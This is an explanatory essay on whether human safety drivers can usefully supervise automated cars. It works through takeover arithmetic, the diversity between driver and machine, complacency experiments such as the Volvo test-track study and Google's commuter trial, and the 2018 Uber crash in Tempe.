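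Hars also argues that a car that can safely hand over to its driver in sudden heavy rain hardly needs the driver. The car has to keep driving until the driver is ready, which takes more than a few seconds. If it can do that safely, he says, it can probably drive long distances in heavy rain. But Hars treats driving in rain as something a car either can or can't do, when the risk of a crash grows with distance. Suppose a car crashes once every 1,000 miles in heavy rain. At 60 miles an hour, it covers half a mile during a 30-second handover, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of crashing. Over 100 miles, the chance is almost 1 in 10. Such a car can usually wait safely for its driver but should not carry on without one.

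### When the supervisor's interventions cause crashes

A supervisor makes the car safer only by preventing more crashes than their harmful interventions cause. The difference is:

*net crashes prevented = autonomy failure rate × (1 − miss probability) − needless takeover rate × crash probability per needless takeover*

In the earlier example, the supervisor of the car with 0.2 failures per million miles misses 60 per cent of them and so prevents 0.08 crashes per million miles. If the supervisor also makes 80 needless takeovers per million miles, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a crash, the takeovers cause 80 × 0.001 = 0.08 crashes. The car then crashes 0.2 times per million miles with or without a supervisor.

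Eighty needless takeovers per million miles is one every 12,500 miles. A supervisor who covers 100 miles each working day would make one about every six months, which seems very restrained. The next table repeats this calculation for three of the cars from the earlier example, with the same invented 1-in-1,000 risk.

| Autonomy failures per million miles | Miss probability | Crashes prevented per million miles | Needless takeovers per million miles that cancel the benefit | Miles per needless takeover at that point |
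|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 45 | 45,000 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1,200 | 833 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 80 | 12,500 |

The supervisor of the worst car can take over needlessly every 25 miles and still do more good than harm. Needless takeovers at the same rate in the best car would cause 40 crashes per million miles.

The result depends heavily on the assumed risk per takeover. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is surely too high for someone who calmly takes the wheel and drives for a mile, since a driver who crashes twice per million miles runs that risk over 500 miles of ordinary driving. It may not be too high for someone who brakes hard in dense traffic. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) notes that in road tests of some automated vehicles, hard braking frequently got the vehicle hit from behind. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the supervisor of the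 best car could make 800 needless takeovers per million miles, or one every two and a half weeks, before they cancelled the benefit.

Better driving might not reduce needless takeovers. Terrosi and colleagues point out that an improved system could learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that provoke risky emergency action from whatever is monitoring it. A human supervisor might react similarly to a car that merges into a gap no person would choose. But people who have come to trust a car probably take over less often, so the complacency that makes them miss failures may also stop them from causing crashes.

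Needless takeovers can also cancel the benefit of supervision without making the car dangerous. At the 1-in-1,000 risk, the best car's supervisor would have to make 1,880 needless takeovers per million miles, or about one a week, for the car to crash as often as a human driver. So a company that keeps a supervisor only as a precaution can tolerate many needless takeovers.

### What a worse driver can still catch

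A worse driver can make a better one safer if the two make different mistakes. Reliability engineers call this diversity, and it is the best reply to Bainbridge and Hars.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied breast-cancer screening in which a computer marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. They point out that a computer that is especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful, even if it is much worse at most others. The same reasoning applies to a car, although there the human checks the computer. A human who is worse at most driving could still be a useful supervisor if they are especially good at handling the situations the computer finds hardest.

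If two checkers examine the same case separately, the probability that both fail is:

*P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails) + covariance*

The covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for one driver are also hard for the other. It is zero if the two fail independently, positive if they tend to fail on the same cases, and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails.

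For example, suppose there are 1,000 dangerous situations on the road. Half are sudden, such as a child running out between parked cars, and half are unusual but slow to develop, such as a road worker waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. The driving system fails in 50 of them. The supervisor would fail in 90 per cent of the sudden ones and 10 per cent of the unusual ones, a total of 500, or ten times as many as the system.

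Suppose the supervisor misses 10 per cent of the system's strange failures and 90 per cent of its sudden ones, and every missed failure causes a crash. If 45 failures are strange and 5 are sudden, an average of 9 crashes remain. If 45 are sudden and 5 are strange, an average of 41 remain. Multiplying the 50 failures by the supervisor's average miss rate of 50 per cent would predict 25 crashes in both cases. The system and the supervisor have the same average ability each time, but the supervisor prevents 82 per cent of the crashes in the first case and 18 per cent in the second.

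The miss probability of 0.6 could be an average over a similar mixture. For example, half of the 0.2 failures per million miles might be easy for a person to recognise, with a miss probability of 0.2, and the other half might be split-second failures that nobody can catch. The supervisor would then miss 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12 failures per million miles, or 60 per cent. All of the 0.08 crashes prevented per million miles would come from the easy half, so better training and closer attention could reduce the overall miss probability to 0.5 at best.

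How much the supervisor helps after the software improves also depends on which failures the update removes. Suppose an update removes nine-tenths of the easy failures, leaving 0.01 easy and 0.1 split-second failures per million miles. The same supervisor, just as alert as before, now misses 93 per cent of failures and prevents only 0.008 crashes per million miles. If the update had instead removed nine-tenths of the split-second failures, the car would have failed equally often, but the supervisor would have missed only 27 per cent of failures.

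Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, prove that when one piece of software checks another, the proportion of failures the checker catches can't be defined without specifying the system it checks. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, similarly conclude that the value of combining several ways of finding software faults depends on subtle interactions between them. A developer therefore can't assume that its supervisors' probability of missing a failure will stay the same from one version of the driving software to the next, even if the supervisors stay equally attentive.

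Popov and Strigini add that improving the main system can make the combination worse. In the example, an update might remove all the easy failures but raise the split-second ones from 0.1 to 0.15 per million miles. The car alone would then crash 25 per cent less often, but the supervised car would crash 25 per cent more often, at 0.15 instead of 0.12 per million miles.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated car. They took a neural network at different stages of its training, let each version drive the same scenarios, and recorded the crashes. Then they replayed the recordings with an automatic monitor that used lidar to detect obstacles and could brake in the last two seconds before impact. Further training sometimes made the monitor less effective, and could even make the car safer on its own but less safe with the monitor. The simulation was primitive and the monitor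 wasn't a person. But the monitor's attention couldn't lapse, so a checker can become less effective simply because the remaining failures are ones it can't handle. Human supervisors would have this problem in addition to any loss of attention.

A less able driver can therefore usefully supervise a better one if the two fail in different situations. Whether a particular supervisor is useful depends on which mistakes the car still makes, and the school-bus incidents suggest that some automated cars still make mistakes a person would recognise. Checking can also be easier than driving, since a supervisor only has to notice that something is wrong. However, Popov and Strigini warn that a simple checker won't necessarily fail in different cases from the system it checks.

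A developer could try to use this difference by telling safety drivers to intervene in strange, slow situations and leave sudden hazards to the car. In the example, supervisors would miss no additional failures, because they catch no split-second ones anyway, and they should make fewer needless takeovers. An emergency scene might also be conspicuous enough to make a bored supervisor look up. But with 0.1 easy failures per million miles, a supervisor who covers 100 miles each working day would meet one every 400 years on average. In a fleet with 400 supervisors, about one would meet such a failure each year, and all 400 would have to be ready for it.

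## Experiments on how drivers respond to rare automation failures

A fleet may go years without a failure that its supervisors need to catch, so researchers make a car or a simulator fail on purpose, usually within an hour, and record what the person supervising it does. The results help show whether people stop watching a reliable car, and whether those who are watching will act when it fails.

### Watching a clock and watching a machine

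During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. The test lasted two hours, and accuracy fell after the first 30 minutes, according to Scientific American. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge relied on such studies when she argued that operators can't monitor a plant where little happens.

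In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied 40 people who, unlike Mackworth's clock watchers, had a machine to rely on. The participants flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others its reliability changed every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than those with the changing routine. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency.

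The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't show that people monitor a good machine worse than a bad one. The result still matters for cars, because an automated car's reliability seems very constant to the person inside between updates.

Participants who only had to monitor the automated routine detected its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. This favours supervision, since safety drivers also have only one job. But these sessions lasted half an hour, which is about when Mackworth's clock watchers, who also had only one job, began to miss more signals. Experience may not help much. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in experts as well as novices, and reports that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

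### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examines the recordings of 76 of those drivers second by second.

Each of the 76 drivers spent 30 minutes at the wheel of a Volvo on a track near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The Volvo seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was operating it. The researchers had told the drivers to supervise continuously and to steer or brake whenever necessary, and had warned them that the car might not handle objects in the lane. Sixty drivers heard these instructions in a classroom and 16 read them. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder on the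 display.

After half an hour the two cars came over a crest, and a stationary object, either a bag of rubbish or an inflatable car, appeared in the lane about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane and revealed it when the Volvo was about three seconds away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object. All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

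| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met the inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Met the bag of rubbish | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

The timing shows that drivers can notice a hazard without expecting to have to deal with it. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at nearly the same time, a median of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the object. But the low-trust drivers began to steer 1.9 seconds before the object, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 16 metres in that extra 0.8 seconds. Of the drivers who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

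A supervisor has to conclude that the car won't act by itself before stepping in. Half an hour of faultless driving is evidence that it will, and the better the car, the more often a supervisor who waits will be right. Waiting is therefore a fairly reasonable habit to learn from a good car, even though it is disastrous when the car fails to act.

The trust figures need some caution, because the researchers asked about trust after the event, and drivers who had just hit a bag of rubbish may have said they trusted the car to explain why they hit it. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) that doesn't depend on what drivers said. It compared drivers using adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes for the car in front, with drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never does. When the car in front braked and the adaptive system failed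 to respond, without any warning, its users braked later than the other drivers, who saw the same thing but expected to have to brake themselves.

Watching the road still mattered in the Volvo study, where seven in ten of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to it during the preceding half-hour. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed also tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after Pipkorn and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. Poor attention earlier in the drive may have left some drivers less aware of the situation when they had to act. So a safety case needs evidence that supervisors watch the road, but that evidence alone won't show that they will intervene.

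Twenty-one of the 76 drivers crashed, which gives a miss probability of 0.28 (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.19 to 0.39). In the earlier worked example, a car with 50 failures per million miles needed supervisors who missed no more than 4 per cent of them. If its supervisors missed failures as often as the Volvo drivers did, it would have 14 crashes per million miles, seven times the human rate. But the study measured only one kind of failure, which gave drivers a full view of the object for about three seconds. People would surely miss fewer failures in which the car drifted slowly towards the kerb.

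*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a similar crash on a public road in December 2022, which suggests that drivers don't crash only because they are on a test track and know that the obstacle is soft. A car with Level 2 assistance ran into an engineering vehicle at roadworks on a straight, well-lit expressway with nothing blocking the view. The car began emergency braking too late and never warned its driver, who relied on it too much, according to the paper.

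### Google's employees on the freeway

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had encountered the problem in 2012, when it lent cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commutes. They drove themselves onto the freeway, settled into a lane and switched on the software. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), Google told them to pay attention 100 per cent of the time. They signed a promise to do so and knew that a camera was recording them.

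The volunteers said that the system made their commutes less tiring, but they broke their promise to watch the road. One turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop so that he could charge his phone. According to Business Insider, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later said that another volunteer had fallen asleep at about 55 miles an hour and that Google stopped the project after that.

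The company concluded that it should build cars that need no human intervention, partly because of its employees' behaviour. It doubted that it could solve the handoff problem, which is to keep people engaged enough to take control when necessary. It also wanted to serve people who can't drive.

All this comes from the company's own accounts, not from a published study. They omit the number of volunteers, the distance they drove, how often they looked away and whether anyone missed a failure. The laptop and the nap may have been the two worst moments of the trial. Waymo also sells rides in driverless cars, so it has an interest in persuading people that supervised ones don't work. But Google gave up a product that it might have sold years before it had a driverless taxi, which suggests that the people who saw the recordings took them seriously.

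Volunteers in the trial misbehaved even though they knew a camera was recording them, presumably because looking away had no immediate consequence. This is a small piece of evidence that a camera which only records is a weaker safeguard than one that sets off an alarm.

### The Autopilot drivers who stayed alert

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They used cameras in Teslas on ordinary roads to study what drivers did with Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Of 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, they classed 8,729 as "tricky situations", in which a crash was at least conceivable. Several people reviewed each recording until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they judged that the driver had in every case. The researchers concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning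 that they noticed what mattered and chose sensibly when to leave the driving to the car.

Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, breaks down a slightly different total of 8,682 situations. The driver took over before the problem developed in 90.6 per cent of them and reacted promptly after it developed in 4.5 per cent. The remaining 4.9 per cent were "other".

This result is evidence against any claim that people can't supervise a car. The drivers used the system on real commutes, some of them for many months, whereas the Volvo drivers had only half an hour of experience with their car. Thousands of recordings that several people checked deserve at least as much weight as Google's anecdotes.

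But the method could hardly have detected a driver who failed to notice a hazard. The researchers started from disengagements, and a driver who never notices a hazard doesn't disengage in response to it. If the car then narrowly missed the hazard, the event wouldn't be among the 18,928 disengagements. A hazard that ended in a crash would have come to light, but the data contained no crashes, and none was likely. The study covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8 per cent) under Autopilot. At the human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, one would expect only 0.2 crashes in those Autopilot miles.

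The high share of anticipatory takeovers also limits what we can infer about failures. A driver who switches Autopilot off before a confusing junction has shown good judgement, but nobody knows whether the car would have failed there. Only the prompt reactions, of which there were about 390, resemble the task the Volvo drivers faced. With no misses in 390 cases, the upper limit on the miss probability is about 0.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That would be an excellent result for a supervisor if each case had been a real failure and the data had included any misses that occurred.

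The participants weren't typical either. Edward Niedermeyer points out in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* that the researchers recruited owners partly through online forums full of Tesla enthusiasts, who might have been on their best behaviour. Other participants borrowed cars from MIT after having their driving records checked and receiving more training than a buyer gets. The sample therefore represents the general public poorly, though it is somewhat closer to the safety drivers a developer would select and train.

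Autopilot's weaknesses may explain much of the drivers' vigilance. A tricky situation arose about once every 13 Autopilot miles, which is roughly every quarter of an hour at motorway speed. This puts the Autopilot of that time in Koopman and Osyk's region 2, where problems occur often enough to keep the supervisor alert. According to The Drive, the MIT researchers acknowledged that drivers might have learned Autopilot's limits from its imperfections and from experimenting with it on unsuitable roads.

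Interviews with Tesla owners fit this explanation. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one owner describes the car braking from 80 miles an hour to about 40 on a clear interstate for no reason, and says they didn't use the system for about a month afterward. Drivers who had experienced such incidents were more likely to disengage the automation. A frightening mistake can therefore keep drivers wary for a long time. But this mistake was visible and harmless, and it might not teach a driver to expect the opposite error, failing to brake for a real obstacle.

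This evidence doesn't prove that a better Autopilot would have produced worse supervisors. The MIT study had no comparison group driving a more reliable car, and the drivers' freedom to choose when to use the system might explain the result equally well. *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study* (Loveday, 2021) reports a later analysis of MIT data in which drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on. That is compatible with functional vigilance if they looked away only when it was safe, but a more reliable car would make that judgement harder to learn.

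### What happens after the takeover

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 short recordings of real takeovers by 364 drivers using various Level 2 systems. They excluded takeovers for planned manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes, which left 6,206. Like the MIT researchers, they have recordings only of drivers who took over, so they can't say how many others should have.

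Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the driver took control. For each case they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the vehicles would take to collide if both kept their current speeds. In 78.5 per cent of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

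The takeovers didn't necessarily increase the danger, since the gap was already closing and brakes need time to work. But the time of a takeover doesn't show when the danger ended, because a supervisor who takes over one second before the last possible moment may still crash.

Wang and Zhou also built a model of how drivers brake by hand and compared it with what the automated systems had done just before each takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the vehicle ahead was growing larger in the driver's view faster than it would have if a person had been driving. People seem to compare the car with their own driving and step in when it brakes later than they would. This works well with a car that drives like a person. If a car habitually brakes late but safely, its supervisor must either keep interrupting it or learn to tolerate late braking. A supervisor who learns to tolerate it loses the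 most useful sign that the car isn't going to brake at all.

### Countermeasures that changed the response, and those that changed only gaze

The Volvo study tested the most common remedies together. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and instructions covered the type of obstacle they met, yet more than a quarter of the 76 drivers crashed. Because every driver received both instructions and reminders, the crash rate doesn't show how many more would have crashed without them.

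The test of the hands-on-wheel rule was cleaner, and it found that the rule didn't make drivers steer sooner. Half of the 60 drivers with classroom training had to hold the wheel, and nearly all of them did. That group began to steer a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, and the other group 1.6 seconds before, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Holding the wheel may help with other failures. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road then had to hold the wheel. When the car silently began to drift out of its lane, more drivers in this scheme intervened successfully. This is one of the few reminder systems with evidence that it improved the response to a failure. Unlike systems that only remind drivers, it imposed a consequence for inattention. The failure was also a steering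 fault, which a driver holding the wheel might feel as well as see.

Over longer periods, people learn how to satisfy a reminder system. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a Tesla Model 3 for a month and examined 3,858 reminders. The car checked for attention by sensing small steering wheel movements. If it sensed none, it flashed a message, then added one tone, then two, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

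The drivers learned to respond to the first message faster, so fewer reminders escalated as the month went on. There were 16 lockouts in all, with fewer later in the month. But the drivers also spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more. In effect, they had learned how long they could ignore the road before getting a reminder. Mueller and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion that a strict system can shape what drivers do. The system they studied rewarded nudging the wheel, and drivers got better at it. One that tracked their eyes would presumably have taught them to face forwards, though the Volvo study suggests that this wouldn't be enough. Mueller and colleagues staged no failures, so they couldn't measure whether drivers who responded faster to reminders would also respond faster to danger.

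Warnings about the danger itself look much more effective. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a second test-track experiment in which the car asked drivers to take over shortly before a hazard came into view. All the drivers resumed control, none crashed, and they handled the hazard about as well as they did after driving by hand. The warning may not account for the whole difference between the two experiments, because they also differed in other ways, including shorter automated drives of under 15 minutes in the second. But the warning does make clear that the car won't act, which the Volvo drivers who crashed hadn't grasped.

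Such warnings don't help with failures that the system doesn't detect. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) explores displays for Level 2 cars that could help by showing what the system has detected and where it plans to go. If a pedestrian on the road is missing from the display, or the planned path runs through them, the driver can tell in advance that the car won't brake. This addresses the hardest step of the supervisor's task. However, the driver has to look at the display, and may stop comparing it with the road after finding it correct for a year.

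There is much less evidence about trained safety drivers. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) reports that Waymo has proposed monitoring cameras, training to recognise fatigue, self-assessments during each shift, frequent breaks and small tasks such as pressing a button on the wheel after a long quiet stretch. These measures are sensible against sleepiness. The button would show whether the supervisor is awake, but that may not be enough to prevent a crash, since the Volvo drivers who crashed were also awake.

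Sleepiness is a danger even for professionals. Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* describes a lone Waymo safety driver who appeared to doze off after about an hour on the road in June 2018. The driver touched the accelerator, which switched off the software, and didn't take the wheel, so the car hit the median. The software hadn't failed, and the supervisor's intervention caused the crash. A second person in the car might well have prevented it, but we can't tell from one incident how often trained supervisors fall asleep, or how many failures they miss when awake.

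### Half an hour in place of twenty years

In 30 minutes at 70 kilometres an hour, a driver in the Volvo experiment covered at most 35 kilometres (about 22 miles) before the staged failure. A car that fails twice per million miles would on average go 500,000 miles between failures. To observe 76 failures of such a car without staging any, researchers would need 38 million miles of driving. No experiment can reproduce such long stretches without a failure, so supervisors who have experienced them are the ones whose performance is hardest to establish.

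These experiments could overestimate or underestimate how well a real supervisor would respond. Participants suspect that something will happen, so they are more alert than a supervisor in an uneventful fifth year. They also have little practice with the car and no job to lose, so a good safety driver might outperform them. Years of flawless driving by the car seem more likely to make people slower to intervene than faster, since the Volvo drivers began expecting the car to cope after only half an hour. How much slower is a guess, and the worked examples showed that the amount matters.

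An experiment can also surprise each participant only about once. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses a simulated car that silently steers towards a motorcycle in every automated trial, after telling participants that the system may make errors and cause collisions. This design is useful for studying how people regain control, but by the second trial participants have every reason to expect a failure. With one measurement per person, a developer would need to test 74 people, with no misses, to show with 95 per cent confidence that supervisors miss no more than 4 per cent of failures. Showing that they meet the 0.2 per cent limit that the worked example set for a car with 1,000 failures per million miles would take almost 1,500 people.

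A developer could test its safety drivers in more realistic conditions by staging harmless failures during ordinary shifts, without telling them when. This would measure the miss probability in people with long experience of the car, and regular surprises might keep them from assuming that it will always drive correctly. The measurement would apply only while the staging continued, and only to failures mild enough to stage among other road users, since it would be irresponsible to make a car turn towards oncoming traffic as a test.

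## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a safety driver in Tempe, Arizona, faced an unstaged failure while Uber was testing its driving software in a Volvo SUV. At 9:58 on a Sunday evening, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from sensor logs and cabin video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

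### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. It was travelling at about 44 miles an hour in the right lane of a dry, street-lit road. Herzberg was crossing from the left, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console.

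| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | Looking down |
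| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hears an alert |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. After each reclassification, it therefore treated her as stationary, or as a vehicle or bicycle that would stay in its lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had classified them as a pedestrian and tracked them continuously, and it never classified Herzberg as one. It planned, 1.5 seconds before impact, to steer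 around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

### Emergency braking without a warning

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt increase in braking. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real. The safety driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert.

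If the permitted braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Vasquez therefore got her first warning 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

An alert at the start of the emergency would also have come too late. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg at that point. In police tests at the site, the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, which would stop it from 43 miles an hour in about 21 metres. A supervisor would have had less than a tenth of a second to get the brakes fully on. To do the job Uber had assigned, the supervisor had to notice the danger before the software detected it and realise that the car wasn't going to respond.

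Uber delayed braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The danger was plausible. In the 18 months before the crash, its test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking. The NTSB accepts that a short delay may be technically reasonable, but says that the delay, along with the decision not to brake to soften a crash, removed layers of protection.

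Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

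Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned Vasquez that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, although her phone was already streaming. A warning can therefore get even a badly distracted supervisor to take over, but it has to come several seconds before the danger. In the crash, the software recognised the danger too late to give her that much time.

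### Would an attentive supervisor have prevented the crash?

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. The estimate goes as low as two seconds because the car was leaving a bend when its radar first detected her, and drivers in a bend don't usually look beyond their lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds and about 74 metres before impact, and nothing blocked the view. The Board concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

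This conclusion is probably right, but the Board based its estimate on how an attentive driver would respond, and a supervisor's task is different. A driver brakes on seeing a pedestrian in the way, while a supervisor first has to conclude that the car won't brake. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The car was also slowing slightly for a planned right turn, which a watchful supervisor might have mistaken for a response to Herzberg. Some drivers in the Volvo test-track study hit the obstacle even though they were watching the road.

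### From two people to one

Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

The safety driver was alone in the car, but until the autumn of 2017 Uber had used two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, monitored the car's path and noted unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, gave both jobs to the safety driver, and used the change to put more cars on the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

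The second person's main job was to take notes, but the NTSB points out that they could also have spotted a hazard and reminded the first person to watch the road. Having a colleague in the next seat also makes it harder to watch a television show at work. Removing the second person meant that the only person watching the road sometimes had to look away to use the tablet.

Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, wrote that Uber dropped the second person because "everything was going so well". If he is right, Uber relaxed supervision as its software improved, the mistake that Koopman and Osyk warn against. Uber itself said that it wanted more cars on the road and that the tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. The NTSB mentions no test of whether one person caught failures as reliably as two.

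Each car had a camera facing the safety driver, but managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 safety drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It kept no record of checks in which managers found nothing wrong, so it couldn't tell how common phone use was.

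Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had finished a three-week training course, completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and never received a reprimand. In late 2017 Uber gave her an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Her managers had good reason to think well of her, but they could not tell from this record whether she watched the road.

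### The Board's findings and the criminal case

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers and lack of adequate measures against complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

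The Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. He called the actions of both the software and the safety driver "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

The Board made recommendations to four bodies:

- NHTSA should require companies that test automated vehicles to submit a safety self-assessment, and should check whether their safeguards are adequate, including how they monitor their safety drivers.
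- Arizona should require an application that explains how the company will deal with crashes and inattentive safety drivers, and have experts review it before granting a permit.
- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators should encourage other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

These recommendations would make companies plan for inattention, which Uber had barely done. But they don't explicitly require a company to show what share of failures its safety drivers catch, so it could install a good camera and write a thorough plan without knowing how likely its drivers are to miss a failure.

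In March 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez was the only person they charged. They charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 (Shepardson, 2023). The judge accepted a plea agreement for three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). If Vasquez completed it, the court could reclassify her felony as a misdemeanour.

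The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but Vasquez would have had at least two seconds if she had been watching the road. Her guilty plea settles her legal responsibility, but it gives other companies no reason to think their safety drivers will do better.

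### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. At that speed, hard braking stops the car in about 7 metres. Two people again rode in each car. Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

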